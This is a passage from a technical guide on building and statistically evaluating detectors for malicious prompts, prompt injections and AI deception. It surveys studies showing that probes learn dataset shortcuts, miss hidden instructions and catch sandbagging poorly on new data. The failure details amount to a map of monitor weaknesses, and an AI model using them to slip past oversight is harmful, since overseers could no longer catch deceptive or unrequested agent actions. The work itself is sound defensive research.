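The first probe has no settings to tune, and it would have the same weights even with unlimited training data. A developer who compared the two probes on a validation set from the training sources would choose the wrong one, and a larger validation set would make that mistake more likely.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

A developer with several sources can look for shortcuts by testing on a source that the detector has never seen:

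1. Collect labelled examples from K datasets and record which dataset each example came from.
2. Set one dataset aside and fit the detector on the other K − 1.
3. Score every example in the dataset that was left out.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been left out once.
5. Report the result for each dataset, then pool the scores for an overall figure.

Ordinary cross-validation also tests on unseen examples, but it mixes the datasets before dividing them, so the training folds contain examples from every source in the test fold.

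In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied both procedures to probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark's 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. Two datasets were so similar that Fomin merged them for testing, which left 17.

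The main detector was logistic regression on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin chose standard classifiers to isolate the effect of the test procedure. The main text gives the software's default penalty, but a footnote gives a stronger one for some results. Fomin kept the last layer because it was the conventional choice, although layer 27 transferred slightly better.

The probe's AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test sets from six of the training sources, so it had hardly overfitted its sample. Its AUC fell to 0.912 on datasets left out of training.

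The drop was similar for Gemma-3-27B (from 0.999 to 0.920) and larger for two small Qwen models, which fell to 0.845 and 0.829. These results may be slightly too high because Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets.

Accuracy on the six datasets with their own test sets shows how uneven the losses were:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
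|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | manipulated contexts and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

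The shortcut from the opening example may explain the Enron result. With Enron removed from the training data, many of the remaining emails came from attack datasets, and the probe flagged 17% of the harmless ones.

A detector's performance on one left-out dataset is a poor predictor of its performance on another. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With the smallest Qwen model, it detected none of the InjecAgent attacks.

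For predicting performance on another new source, the relevant sample size is closer to the 17 sources than to the 105,000 prompts. Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, covers only chance variation between prompts. Accuracy across the 17 sources averages 80.6% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the standard error of the mean is about 4 points.

A single dataset can also account for most of the difference between two configurations. Moving the probe from layer 31 to layer 25 lowered overall accuracy by 7.6 points. About 7 of these points came from BIPIA, another set of hidden instructions, where accuracy fell from 63% to 14%.

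Another drawback of pooling is that the pooled AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and any differences in scale between them can lower it. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so they have no AUC of their own.

Even this test can be too easy when a similar dataset remains in the training data. When Fomin left out whole categories instead of single datasets, accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. That category contains two datasets with similar activations, so the probe could still learn from one when only the other was left out. A developer who expects an entirely new kind of harm should test the detector by leaving out whole categories.

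### Shortcuts are hard to remove

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. When all the prompts in a dataset have the same label, a probe can predict that label by recognising the dataset.

This shows that shortcuts are available, but it doesn't prove that the probe uses them. Single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy on five datasets that contain both classes was still 12.5 points lower when Fomin left the dataset out than in cross-validation.

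To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin compared each SAE feature's weight w with its weight after leaving out dataset i:

retention = the lowest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the feature's weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. A retention near 0 means one dataset supplies nearly all the evidence for using the feature, and a negative retention means the feature's direction reverses when that dataset is removed. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

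Deleting those 14 features barely changed performance on the left-out datasets. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information, and so doesn't claim that these particular shortcuts cause the gap.

Removing information about the source dataset from the raw activations made the probe worse. Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best predicted which dataset an example came from, and accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the directions that identify a dataset apparently also help to identify harm. The results varied a lot between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of malicious emails and fell by 34 on InjecAgent.

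Fomin tried six other remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and training against a classifier that guesses the source. None raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Fomin did only limited tuning, so better versions may exist, but a developer can't count on a standard correction to remove shortcuts once the data is collected.

### What happens when harmful prompts become harmless

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, rewrote prompts to study shortcuts in probes. Most of their probes were support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. They trained each probe on last-layer activations from one malicious dataset and one harmless one, so an example's dataset always determined its label.

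Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then trained probes for seven models on harmless instructions from Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, and tested them on other datasets, where they detected 0% to 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench.

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests in HarmBench than of the harmless instructions in Dolly, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. The harmful training prompts were questions, while most requests in HarmBench and AdvBench are instructions. The probes may have learned to separate questions from instructions.

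Training on more sources probably helps. On the same Llama model, Fomin's probe, which was trained on 16 other datasets, caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench, while Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 29% and 42%. But the two studies differ in other ways, including classifier type and threshold choice.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short word sequences occur in each class. The classifiers' accuracy on prompts from the training sources ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a probe recognises harm, because counting words is nearly enough to get one. The comparison doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words.

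A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased them to remove the original phrasing, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical phrasings of harmful prompts. The first result supports this, although some of the rewritten prompts are so odd that they are unlike any training data. The second result is harder to interpret without paraphrases that are still harmful, because a probe that accepts anything unlike its harmful training examples would accept both harmless and harmful paraphrases.

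Particular words also affected the probes, which had false positive rates of 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

Changing the type of probe did not solve the problem. A support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network, all tested on one model, reached 99% accuracy on the training sources but only about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. The neural network did somewhat better than the support vector machine on the paraphrases (90% compared with 83%).

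The language models did far better when used as judges. With one fixed prompt and no extra training, three models caught 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench and accepted at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. Both datasets are well known, so the models may have seen some of the requests in training. Fomin used one of these models as a judge with a different prompt, and it caught 86% of the requests from the two datasets but only 7% of the instructions hidden in other content. A judge that isn't trained on a labelled set avoids learning shortcuts from it, but can still miss a kind of attack that its prompt doesn't describe well.

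### Choosing a deception probe for new scenarios

If no single probe works everywhere, a developer might train several and choose the one that suits the new data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tried this for deception. The training examples were factual statements, presented as a model's words after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The statements were the same under both instructions, so the probe had to learn the effect of the instruction.

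The researchers wrote dozens of instruction pairs, including 16 for specific kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and bluffing. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of model responses:

| Probe | How the researchers chose it | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | from earlier work | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all ten datasets | best on 150 validation examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
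| A different probe for each dataset | best on the test dataset itself | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit on what choosing among these specialised probes could achieve. Natarajan and colleagues ran all the probes on each dataset and reported the highest score. A developer with new data wouldn't know which probe would score highest, and part of that probe's lead comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. For example, if 16 probes all had a true AUC of 0.70 and independent errors, the highest measured AUC would average about 0.765 on 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses. It would be somewhat lower if their errors were correlated.

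To test how much of the ranking was real, the researchers split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real, but the top probe still changed just over half the time.

The gain of 0.032 is a fairer estimate because the researchers didn't reuse the validation examples for testing. But the validation examples came from three of the ten test datasets, so not all the test data came from new sources. The validation set may also have been a poor basis for choosing between probes. On one of the three datasets, the standard probe already had an AUC of 0.984 and the best specialised probe 0.985, so those 50 examples were of little use for distinguishing between good probes.

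Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a developer could pick the right probe from a description of the deception alone. They used a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in 8. Knowing the kind of deception therefore helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

Training on the target data helped far more than choosing among existing probes. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of this performance may come from shortcuts within each dataset, so these probes might fail on data from a new source.

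In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) kept the training data fixed and changed which parts of the activations the probe could use. They trained on 231 role-playing responses from Llama-3.1-8B and tested on three other deception datasets. With no restriction, the probe had an AUC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. It did well on the third dataset, with an AUC of 0.874.

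The researchers reduced the activations to 100 principal components and added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the AUC on labelled target examples. The weights still came only from the role-playing data. With about 15 components, the AUC rose to 0.929 on insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The researchers measured both AUCs on target examples they hadn't used to choose components, so selection noise doesn't inflate the results. Because choosing the components required target labels, these AUCs are still an upper limit for a developer who has none.

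Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe gave about the same AUC as using all the activations, so the features that best separated the role-playing responses were not the ones that transferred.

A language model could find some of the useful components without target labels. It read the role-playing responses with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well that contrast might generalise. For example, it rated a component that mainly reflected medical vocabulary lower than one that contrasted denying something with giving details. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two runs. The AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

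This is promising because the choice uses a description of the problem instead of scarce labels, but the evidence covers only one model and one small training set. The researchers also took the layer from earlier work that had found it best for transfer between domains, so the procedure as a whole may have used information from outside the training source.

### Borrowing labels from a neighbouring kind of harm

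A developer with few labels for one kind of harm may have thousands for another. Martin and Roger fine-tuned language models on 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They then changed the classifier's prompt to ask whether an AI agent in a ControlArena transcript had done something dangerous that nobody requested. Training on the synthetic conversations gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on ControlArena transcripts.

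The ControlArena training and test transcripts came from different environments, so even the directly trained classifier had to generalise somewhat.

Combining both kinds of data also helped. Performance was still improving when the training data contained 14 cyberattack examples for every ControlArena example. But ControlArena has about 4,000 transcripts, so this doesn't show how well the method works with a few dozen. McKenzie and colleagues came closer to testing that, with 32 real examples, and also found that related training data helped.

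Some of the improvement may have little to do with harm. Training on film reviews labelled positive or negative worked surprisingly well on a test for hidden reasoning. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the original model's very poor calibration on that test, which almost any classification training might improve.

Changing the prompt sometimes had no effect on what fine-tuned classifiers flagged. A model trained on cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, even though its prompt specified only cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this overflowing. The same tendency may let the classifier detect new kinds of harm, and it is a fault only if the developer wants a narrow detector.

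A second failure, called sticking, occurred when the prompt changed but the texts still resembled the training data. A model trained to detect cyberattacks answered yes to conversations about cyberattacks even when asked whether the user was French. It had answered the question about the user correctly before training. Further training on general instructions largely fixed both problems and only slightly reduced performance on the original task.

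Paraphrasing the classification prompt didn't affect performance, so a test with reworded prompts wouldn't have revealed either failure. A developer should also ask the classifier an unrelated question about familiar texts.

Martin and Roger used the ControlArena test set to find the learning rate that worked best when training on ControlArena itself, then used that rate for other training data too. This gave direct training an advantage, so the 75% may be too low. Choosing the rate on the test set also probably made the absolute scores on ControlArena slightly too high. A developer without labels from the new domain couldn't choose the rate this way.

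### Do simple detectors transfer better?

The evidence doesn't show a consistent advantage for simple detectors. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) makes one of the better cases for them, comparing probes for unsafe prompts on nine language models and seven benchmarks. One probe scored every layer using the difference of means, and another used optimised linear weights. Both combined the layer scores with logistic regression. On the training benchmarks, the optimised probe had an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.911 for the difference of means. On benchmarks left out of training, both scored 0.889.

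The table compares simpler and more flexible detectors on sources left out of training:

| Study | Simpler detector | More flexible detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin, Llama-3.1-8B | logistic regression, AUC 0.912 | small neural network, AUC 0.841 |
| Fomin, Llama-3.1-8B | logistic regression, AUC 0.912 | SAE probe, AUC 0.838 |
| Fomin, Gemma-3-27B | logistic regression, accuracy 68.3% | SAE probe, accuracy 76.2% |
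| Fomin, Llama-3.1-8B | distance to class means, accuracy 76.0% | logistic regression, accuracy 81.8% |
| Sim and Park, nine models | difference of means, AUC 0.889 | optimised linear weights, AUC 0.889 |

Some of these differences depend on the measure. The neural network had a much lower pooled AUC than logistic regression, but it was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets and equally accurate on two. The method based on distance to class means was more accurate than logistic regression on 9 of the 17, but it did worse overall, mainly because it missed most of the hidden instructions in two large datasets.

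Two other studies favour flexible probes. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) extended the benchmark to 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow* and compared five kinds of probe. The AUC on left-out datasets ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. An attention probe did best, but results depended more on which dataset was left out than on the kind of probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, probes that can use products of features had an F1 score about 10% higher than linear probes on ToxicChat after training on a different dataset. All the probes produced many false alarms on ToxicChat at the standard threshold, so part of this difference may come from the threshold.

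A known weakness in linear probes, such as the failure of linear Gemini probes on very long prompts, is a better reason to choose a flexible probe than a higher score on the training sources. In Sim and Park's experiment, the optimised probe's lead of 0.043 disappeared on new benchmarks.

The best detector can also differ between kinds of harm. Fomin compared a logistic regression probe, tested on datasets left out of its training, with the safety classifier Llama Guard, both at a 3% false positive rate. Llama Guard caught 97% of direct harmful requests and the probe caught 64%. For instructions hidden in other content, Llama Guard caught 27% and the probe caught 60%.

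## How to tune and test with few labels

A developer with few labels should decide how to use each one before looking at any scores. The standard procedures address different problems, and only two of the six below use up labels:

| Procedure | Main problem it addresses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-validation | the search picks a worse configuration | more training runs |
| One-standard-error rule | the search picks a worse configuration | some small but real gains |
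| Nested cross-validation | the reported score is too high | many more training runs |
| Reusable holdout | the reported score is too high after repeated testing | thousands of labels or more |
| Sealed test set | the reported score is too high | every label in the set |
| Whole-case splits | the detector fails on new cases | uneven folds |

### Repeated cross-validation

In repeated cross-validation, the developer scores every configuration by ordinary cross-validation, then draws new folds and scores every configuration again. Each configuration's final score is its average over all the repeats.

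Most of the benefit comes from the first round. In the large-sample theory of Nagler and colleagues, the score from a single split that holds out 20% of the outputs has five times the variance of the score from five-fold cross-validation, because it validates on only that 20%. Averaging over five random splits lowers the ratio to 1.8, and averaging over 20 lowers it to 1.2.

Repeats reduce the remaining chance variation from how the developer divides the outputs, and *Challenges in the Analysis of Mass-Throughput Data* recommends them for small samples. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 as the generally accepted number. But repeats can't remove the chance variation from which 100 outputs the developer collected. Ten repeats produce 1,000 results for the same 100 outputs, so the developer should average each output's results before calculating a standard error.

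A judge with a fixed prompt needs no training, so its overall accuracy is the same however the developer splits the outputs. Repeated cross-validation therefore helps only with detectors that learn from the labels.

### Keeping each case whole

Suppose the 100 outputs come from 20 scenarios, each with one harmful output and four harmless ones. The developer keeps each scenario's outputs together by assigning whole scenarios to five folds, four per fold. If the developer assigned single outputs at random, 99.9% of validation outputs would have at least one other output from the same scenario in the training data, and a probe could score well by recognising scenarios.

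Standard errors should also treat each case as a unit. Ji ran the panel of judges on each claim in six speaking orders, then estimated uncertainty by resampling whole claims, so that the six runs on a claim did not count as independent. The developer can draw 20 scenarios at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of these scores estimates the standard error, although this estimate tends to be too small when there are few scenarios.

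Splitting the data by whole case tests a detector on new scenarios similar to those it was tuned on. To test it on a different kind of data, you need to hold out whole datasets or categories.

### Nested cross-validation

The winner's cross-validation score is too high because the same outputs helped it win. Nested cross-validation avoids this by treating tuning as part of training:

1. Divide the outputs into five outer folds and set one aside.
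2. Run the full tuning procedure on the other four, including its own cross-validation, and train the winning configuration on all four.
3. Score this detector on the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each outer fold has been set aside once, and average the scores.
5. Run the same tuning procedure on all the outputs to build the detector for use.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how much the lowest cross-validation error found during tuning underestimates the true error. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, with 20 in each class and 6,000 random features that carried no information about the class. Every classifier therefore had a true error of 50%. When they tuned one setting of a classifier that compares samples with class averages, its lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8%. For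 a support vector machine with two tuned settings, the average was 41.7%. For each classifier, the estimate was more than 20 points too low on over a fifth of the datasets.

Nested cross-validation gave a slightly pessimistic average error estimate of 54.2% for the first classifier. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but more training data can't help when the features carry no information. More likely, leaving out one sample makes its class the smaller one, which can bias the classifier against that class. Keeping the share of harmful outputs equal across folds avoids this bias. In a second test, 10 of the 6,000 features were informative, and nested cross-validation estimated the support vector machine's error at 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%. The smaller training sets are a plausible explanation for this gap.

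With 50 configurations and five folds at both levels, the nested loops require 1,250 training runs just to choose the winning configurations. This takes little time for small probes. For judges with fixed prompts, the developer can collect the 50 verdicts on each of the 100 outputs once, then run the nested procedure on the stored verdicts.

The nested cross-validation result describes the tuning procedure, and each of the five outer folds may choose a different configuration. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about cross-validation in general and advises building the final model from all the samples. If the outer folds choose very different configurations, there are probably too few labels to tell which one is best.

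Nested cross-validation also requires a procedure that the developer can repeat exactly. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* says that nested cross-validation could in theory also cover the choice between types of classifier, but that this would be very demanding in practice. It can't cover edits that a developer makes to the prompt by hand after reading the judge's mistakes, because nobody can repeat that process five times without remembering the earlier rounds.

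### The one-standard-error rule

A developer can reduce the risk of abandoning a good default by not switching to another configuration just because it scored highest. One option is the one-standard-error rule, which is commonly used to choose the complexity of a statistical model. The developer finds the best cross-validation score, calculates its standard error, and chooses the simplest configuration whose score is within one standard error of the best.

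Suppose the best of several probes misclassifies 10 of the 100 outputs. The standard error of its error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points, so the developer would choose the simplest probe with at most 13 errors. Varma and Simon used a weaker version of this idea. When two settings of their first classifier had the same error, they chose the one that used fewer features.

The rule is too lenient when there are many candidates. If ten alternatives are exactly as good as a simpler default and all errors are independent, at least one will beat the default by more than a standard error about two thirds of the time. Choosing the highest score would replace the default about 91% of the time, so the rule helps, but it is still important to keep the list of candidates short.

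### The reusable holdout

Developers who keep changing a detector after seeing its test score need a different kind of protection. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed keeping the held-out examples behind an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each version of the detector, it compares the average score on the training set with that on the held-out set:

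1. If the difference is below a tolerance, plus some random noise, return the training score.
2. Otherwise, return the held-out score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
3. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Dwork and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, then selected 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout, with a tolerance of 4 points, prevented this overfitting.

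Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout method is unsuitable for 100 labels. Under the constants in the paper's main theorem, answering ten questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence requires about a million held-out examples, even with a budget of one, where the budget limits how often the training and held-out scores can disagree. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with far fewer examples. But a linear probe can fit 100 texts perfectly, so its training score would nearly always differ from its held-out score and quickly use up the budget. The developer could replace the training score with a cross-validation score, because the theorem allows any initial estimate. Even then, an accuracy of 85% measured on 50 held-out outputs has a standard error of 5 points, so the tolerance would have to be too wide to reveal small changes.

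Revealing as little as possible about the held-out results, a simpler idea from the same paper, does help with small sets. Receiving k yes-or-no answers, such as whether accuracy was above 80%, can lead a developer to at most 2ᵏ different detectors. With 50 held-out outputs, the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 19 points for the first detector and 24 points for a detector built after three yes-or-no answers. It would be 39 points after three exact scores, each with 51 possible values.

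### Comparing two detectors on the same outputs

Suppose a default detector misclassifies 15 of 100 fresh outputs and a tuned one misclassifies 10. The tuned detector corrects 9 of the default's errors and makes 4 new ones, so its accuracy is 5 points higher.

Only the 13 outputs on which the detectors disagree provide evidence about which is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin flip. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4, in either direction, is

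2 × (715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.27

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13 heads. A split of 10 to 3 would give p ≈ 0.09, so the tuned detector would need a split of 11 to 2 to reach the usual 5% level. The 5-point gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 12 points.

The test assumes that the outputs are independent, which may not hold when several come from the same scenario. Suppose all 9 corrections come from two scenarios (5 in one and 4 in the other), and the 4 new errors come from four other scenarios. The developer can allow for this by swapping the two detectors' results for whole scenarios instead of single outputs. Of the 64 possible combinations, 34 give a difference of at least 5 errors in either direction, so p rises from 0.27 to 0.53.

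Both p-values are also too low if the developer chose the tuned detector because of its score on these 100 outputs.

### Choosing without proof

A team has to use one of the two detectors, even if the tuned one's better score isn't statistically significant. If wrongly switching to the tuned detector would do no more harm than wrongly keeping the other, the team doesn't need significance and should pick whichever it expects to do better.

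The probability that the tuned detector is better depends on what the team believed before the test. If the team thought every share of disagreements in the tuned detector's favour was equally likely, the 9-to-4 result gives a probability of 91%. This assumption is generous because it treats large differences as quite likely. If the true differences between alternatives and the default instead have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability is about 75%, and the expected gain is only 1.2 points.

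If the default comes from careful earlier work and is 2 points better than a typical alternative, the same result gives the tuned detector only a 43% chance of being better. The team should then keep the default, even though it scored lower.

Switching can also have drawbacks, such as having to set a new threshold and losing the record of how the old detector behaved in use. A team that switches anyway can report that the tuned detector made 5 fewer errors on 100 outputs, with an interval from −2 to 12 points. It shouldn't claim that tuning improved the detector by 5 points.

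### Dividing 100 labels

With only 20 harmful outputs among the 100, each label set aside for testing makes tuning noticeably noisier. If the developer uses a fixed default, they can use all 20 to measure the true positive rate, and catching 18 gives a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. If they use half the outputs for tuning, leaving 10 harmful ones for testing, catching 9 gives an interval from 60% to 98%.

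Some researchers set aside a third group of examples, a selection set, which they use only to choose among the best configurations from the search. Lévesque (2018) tested this while tuning support vector machines on 118 datasets. Schneider and colleagues report that in these tests the selection set made the final classifiers worse on new data, probably because it left less data for the search.

Lévesque found it better to choose the configuration that a Bayesian optimiser's statistical model predicts will score best. This needs no extra labels and can reduce the influence of one lucky result. A developer choosing which layer to probe could do something similar by averaging each layer's score with those of its neighbours.

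A sealed test set also leaves fewer labels for the search, but it gives a fair estimate of the final detector's performance. With 100 labels, the developer should therefore use cross-validation for both training and selection, and set aside at most one other group. If a program can run the whole tuning procedure, nested cross-validation uses the labels better because all 20 harmful outputs contribute to the estimate. The developer needs a sealed test set if people will look at errors and make changes along the way.

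### A protocol for 100 outputs

For the 100 outputs from 20 scenarios, a developer who wants a sealed test set could do the following:

1. Choose a default detector from earlier work. Write down its model, layer or prompt, preprocessing, and the rule for setting its threshold.
2. Write down four alternatives, each meant to fix a plausible weakness of the default. Fix the number of folds and repeats as well.
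3. Randomly assign ten scenarios to tuning and seal the other ten.
4. Score all five detectors on the tuning scenarios. Use repeated cross-validation with whole scenarios for those that need training, and take the majority verdict on each output.
5. For each alternative, count the default's errors that it corrects (b) and the new errors that it adds (c). Leave the default only if b − c is at least 2√(b + c). If several alternatives pass, take the one with the largest b − c.
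6. Train the chosen detector on all ten tuning scenarios and set its threshold by the rule from step 1. Score it and the default once on the sealed scenarios.
7. Report the results, including those of the alternatives that lost.

*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* defines a cross-validation protocol as the list of settings, number of folds and number of repeats that the researcher fixes in advance. Writing these down makes it harder to add another setting after seeing the original ones fail.

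The rule in step 5 requires a lead of about two standard errors. With 13 disagreements, an alternative has to win at least 11 of them, and the chance that any of four alternatives that are only as good as the default does so is at most 4.5%. At the same rate of disagreement, 50 tuning outputs would produce only six or seven disagreements, and an alternative would have to win all of them. The rule will therefore usually keep a decent default.

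The rule can still replace a bad default. If the default misses six of the ten harmful outputs, and an alternative catches four of those six without adding errors, the alternative passes. The rule is less strict with so few disagreements, because an equally good alternative would be right on all four about 6% of the time.

The report might then read: "We compared five configurations on 50 outputs from 10 scenarios and kept the default. On 50 sealed outputs from 10 other scenarios, it caught 8 of 10 harmful outputs (95% interval 49% to 94%) and flagged 2 of 40 harmless ones (1% to 17%)." These intervals treat the outputs as independent, so the one for harmless outputs is probably too narrow.

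The number of configurations should include informal attempts. Sauer and colleagues also note that studies of new prediction models often leave out preprocessing steps, which can prevent others from using the models correctly. A detector's developer should report how they shortened transcripts, rescaled activations and handled borderline labels.

If the result on the ten sealed scenarios is disappointing, the developer can change the detector, but those scenarios then become validation data and a fair test requires new ones. If the result is good, the developer can retrain a probe on all 100 outputs before using it. The sealed result still describes the earlier version, which was trained on half the scenarios, and the retrained probe will need a new threshold.

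### More search or more labels

In the earlier example of 50 configurations tested on 20 harmful outputs, the winner was truly about 2 points better than a typical configuration. Either trying 500 configurations or labelling 20 more harmful outputs would raise this to about 2.9 points. But the larger search inflates the winner's reported score further, while the extra labels reduce the inflation. With either change, the winner would still fall slightly short of a default that is 3 points better than the typical configuration.

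New labels help most when they come from new scenarios. If the correlation within scenarios is 0.3, the 100 outputs in the example carry as much information as 45 independent ones. Labelling another 100 outputs from the same 20 scenarios raises this to 54, while labelling 100 from 20 new scenarios instead raises it to 91.

Deciding between two detectors takes fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either one. Suppose that, across all outputs, the tuned detector corrects the other's errors on 9% and makes new ones on 4%. The developer then needs about 400 fresh outputs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The detectors will agree on about 350 of these, which can't affect the difference in accuracy whatever their true labels are. So the developer can run both detectors on all 400 and label only the 50 or so on which they disagree, without showing the annotators which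 detector flagged which output.
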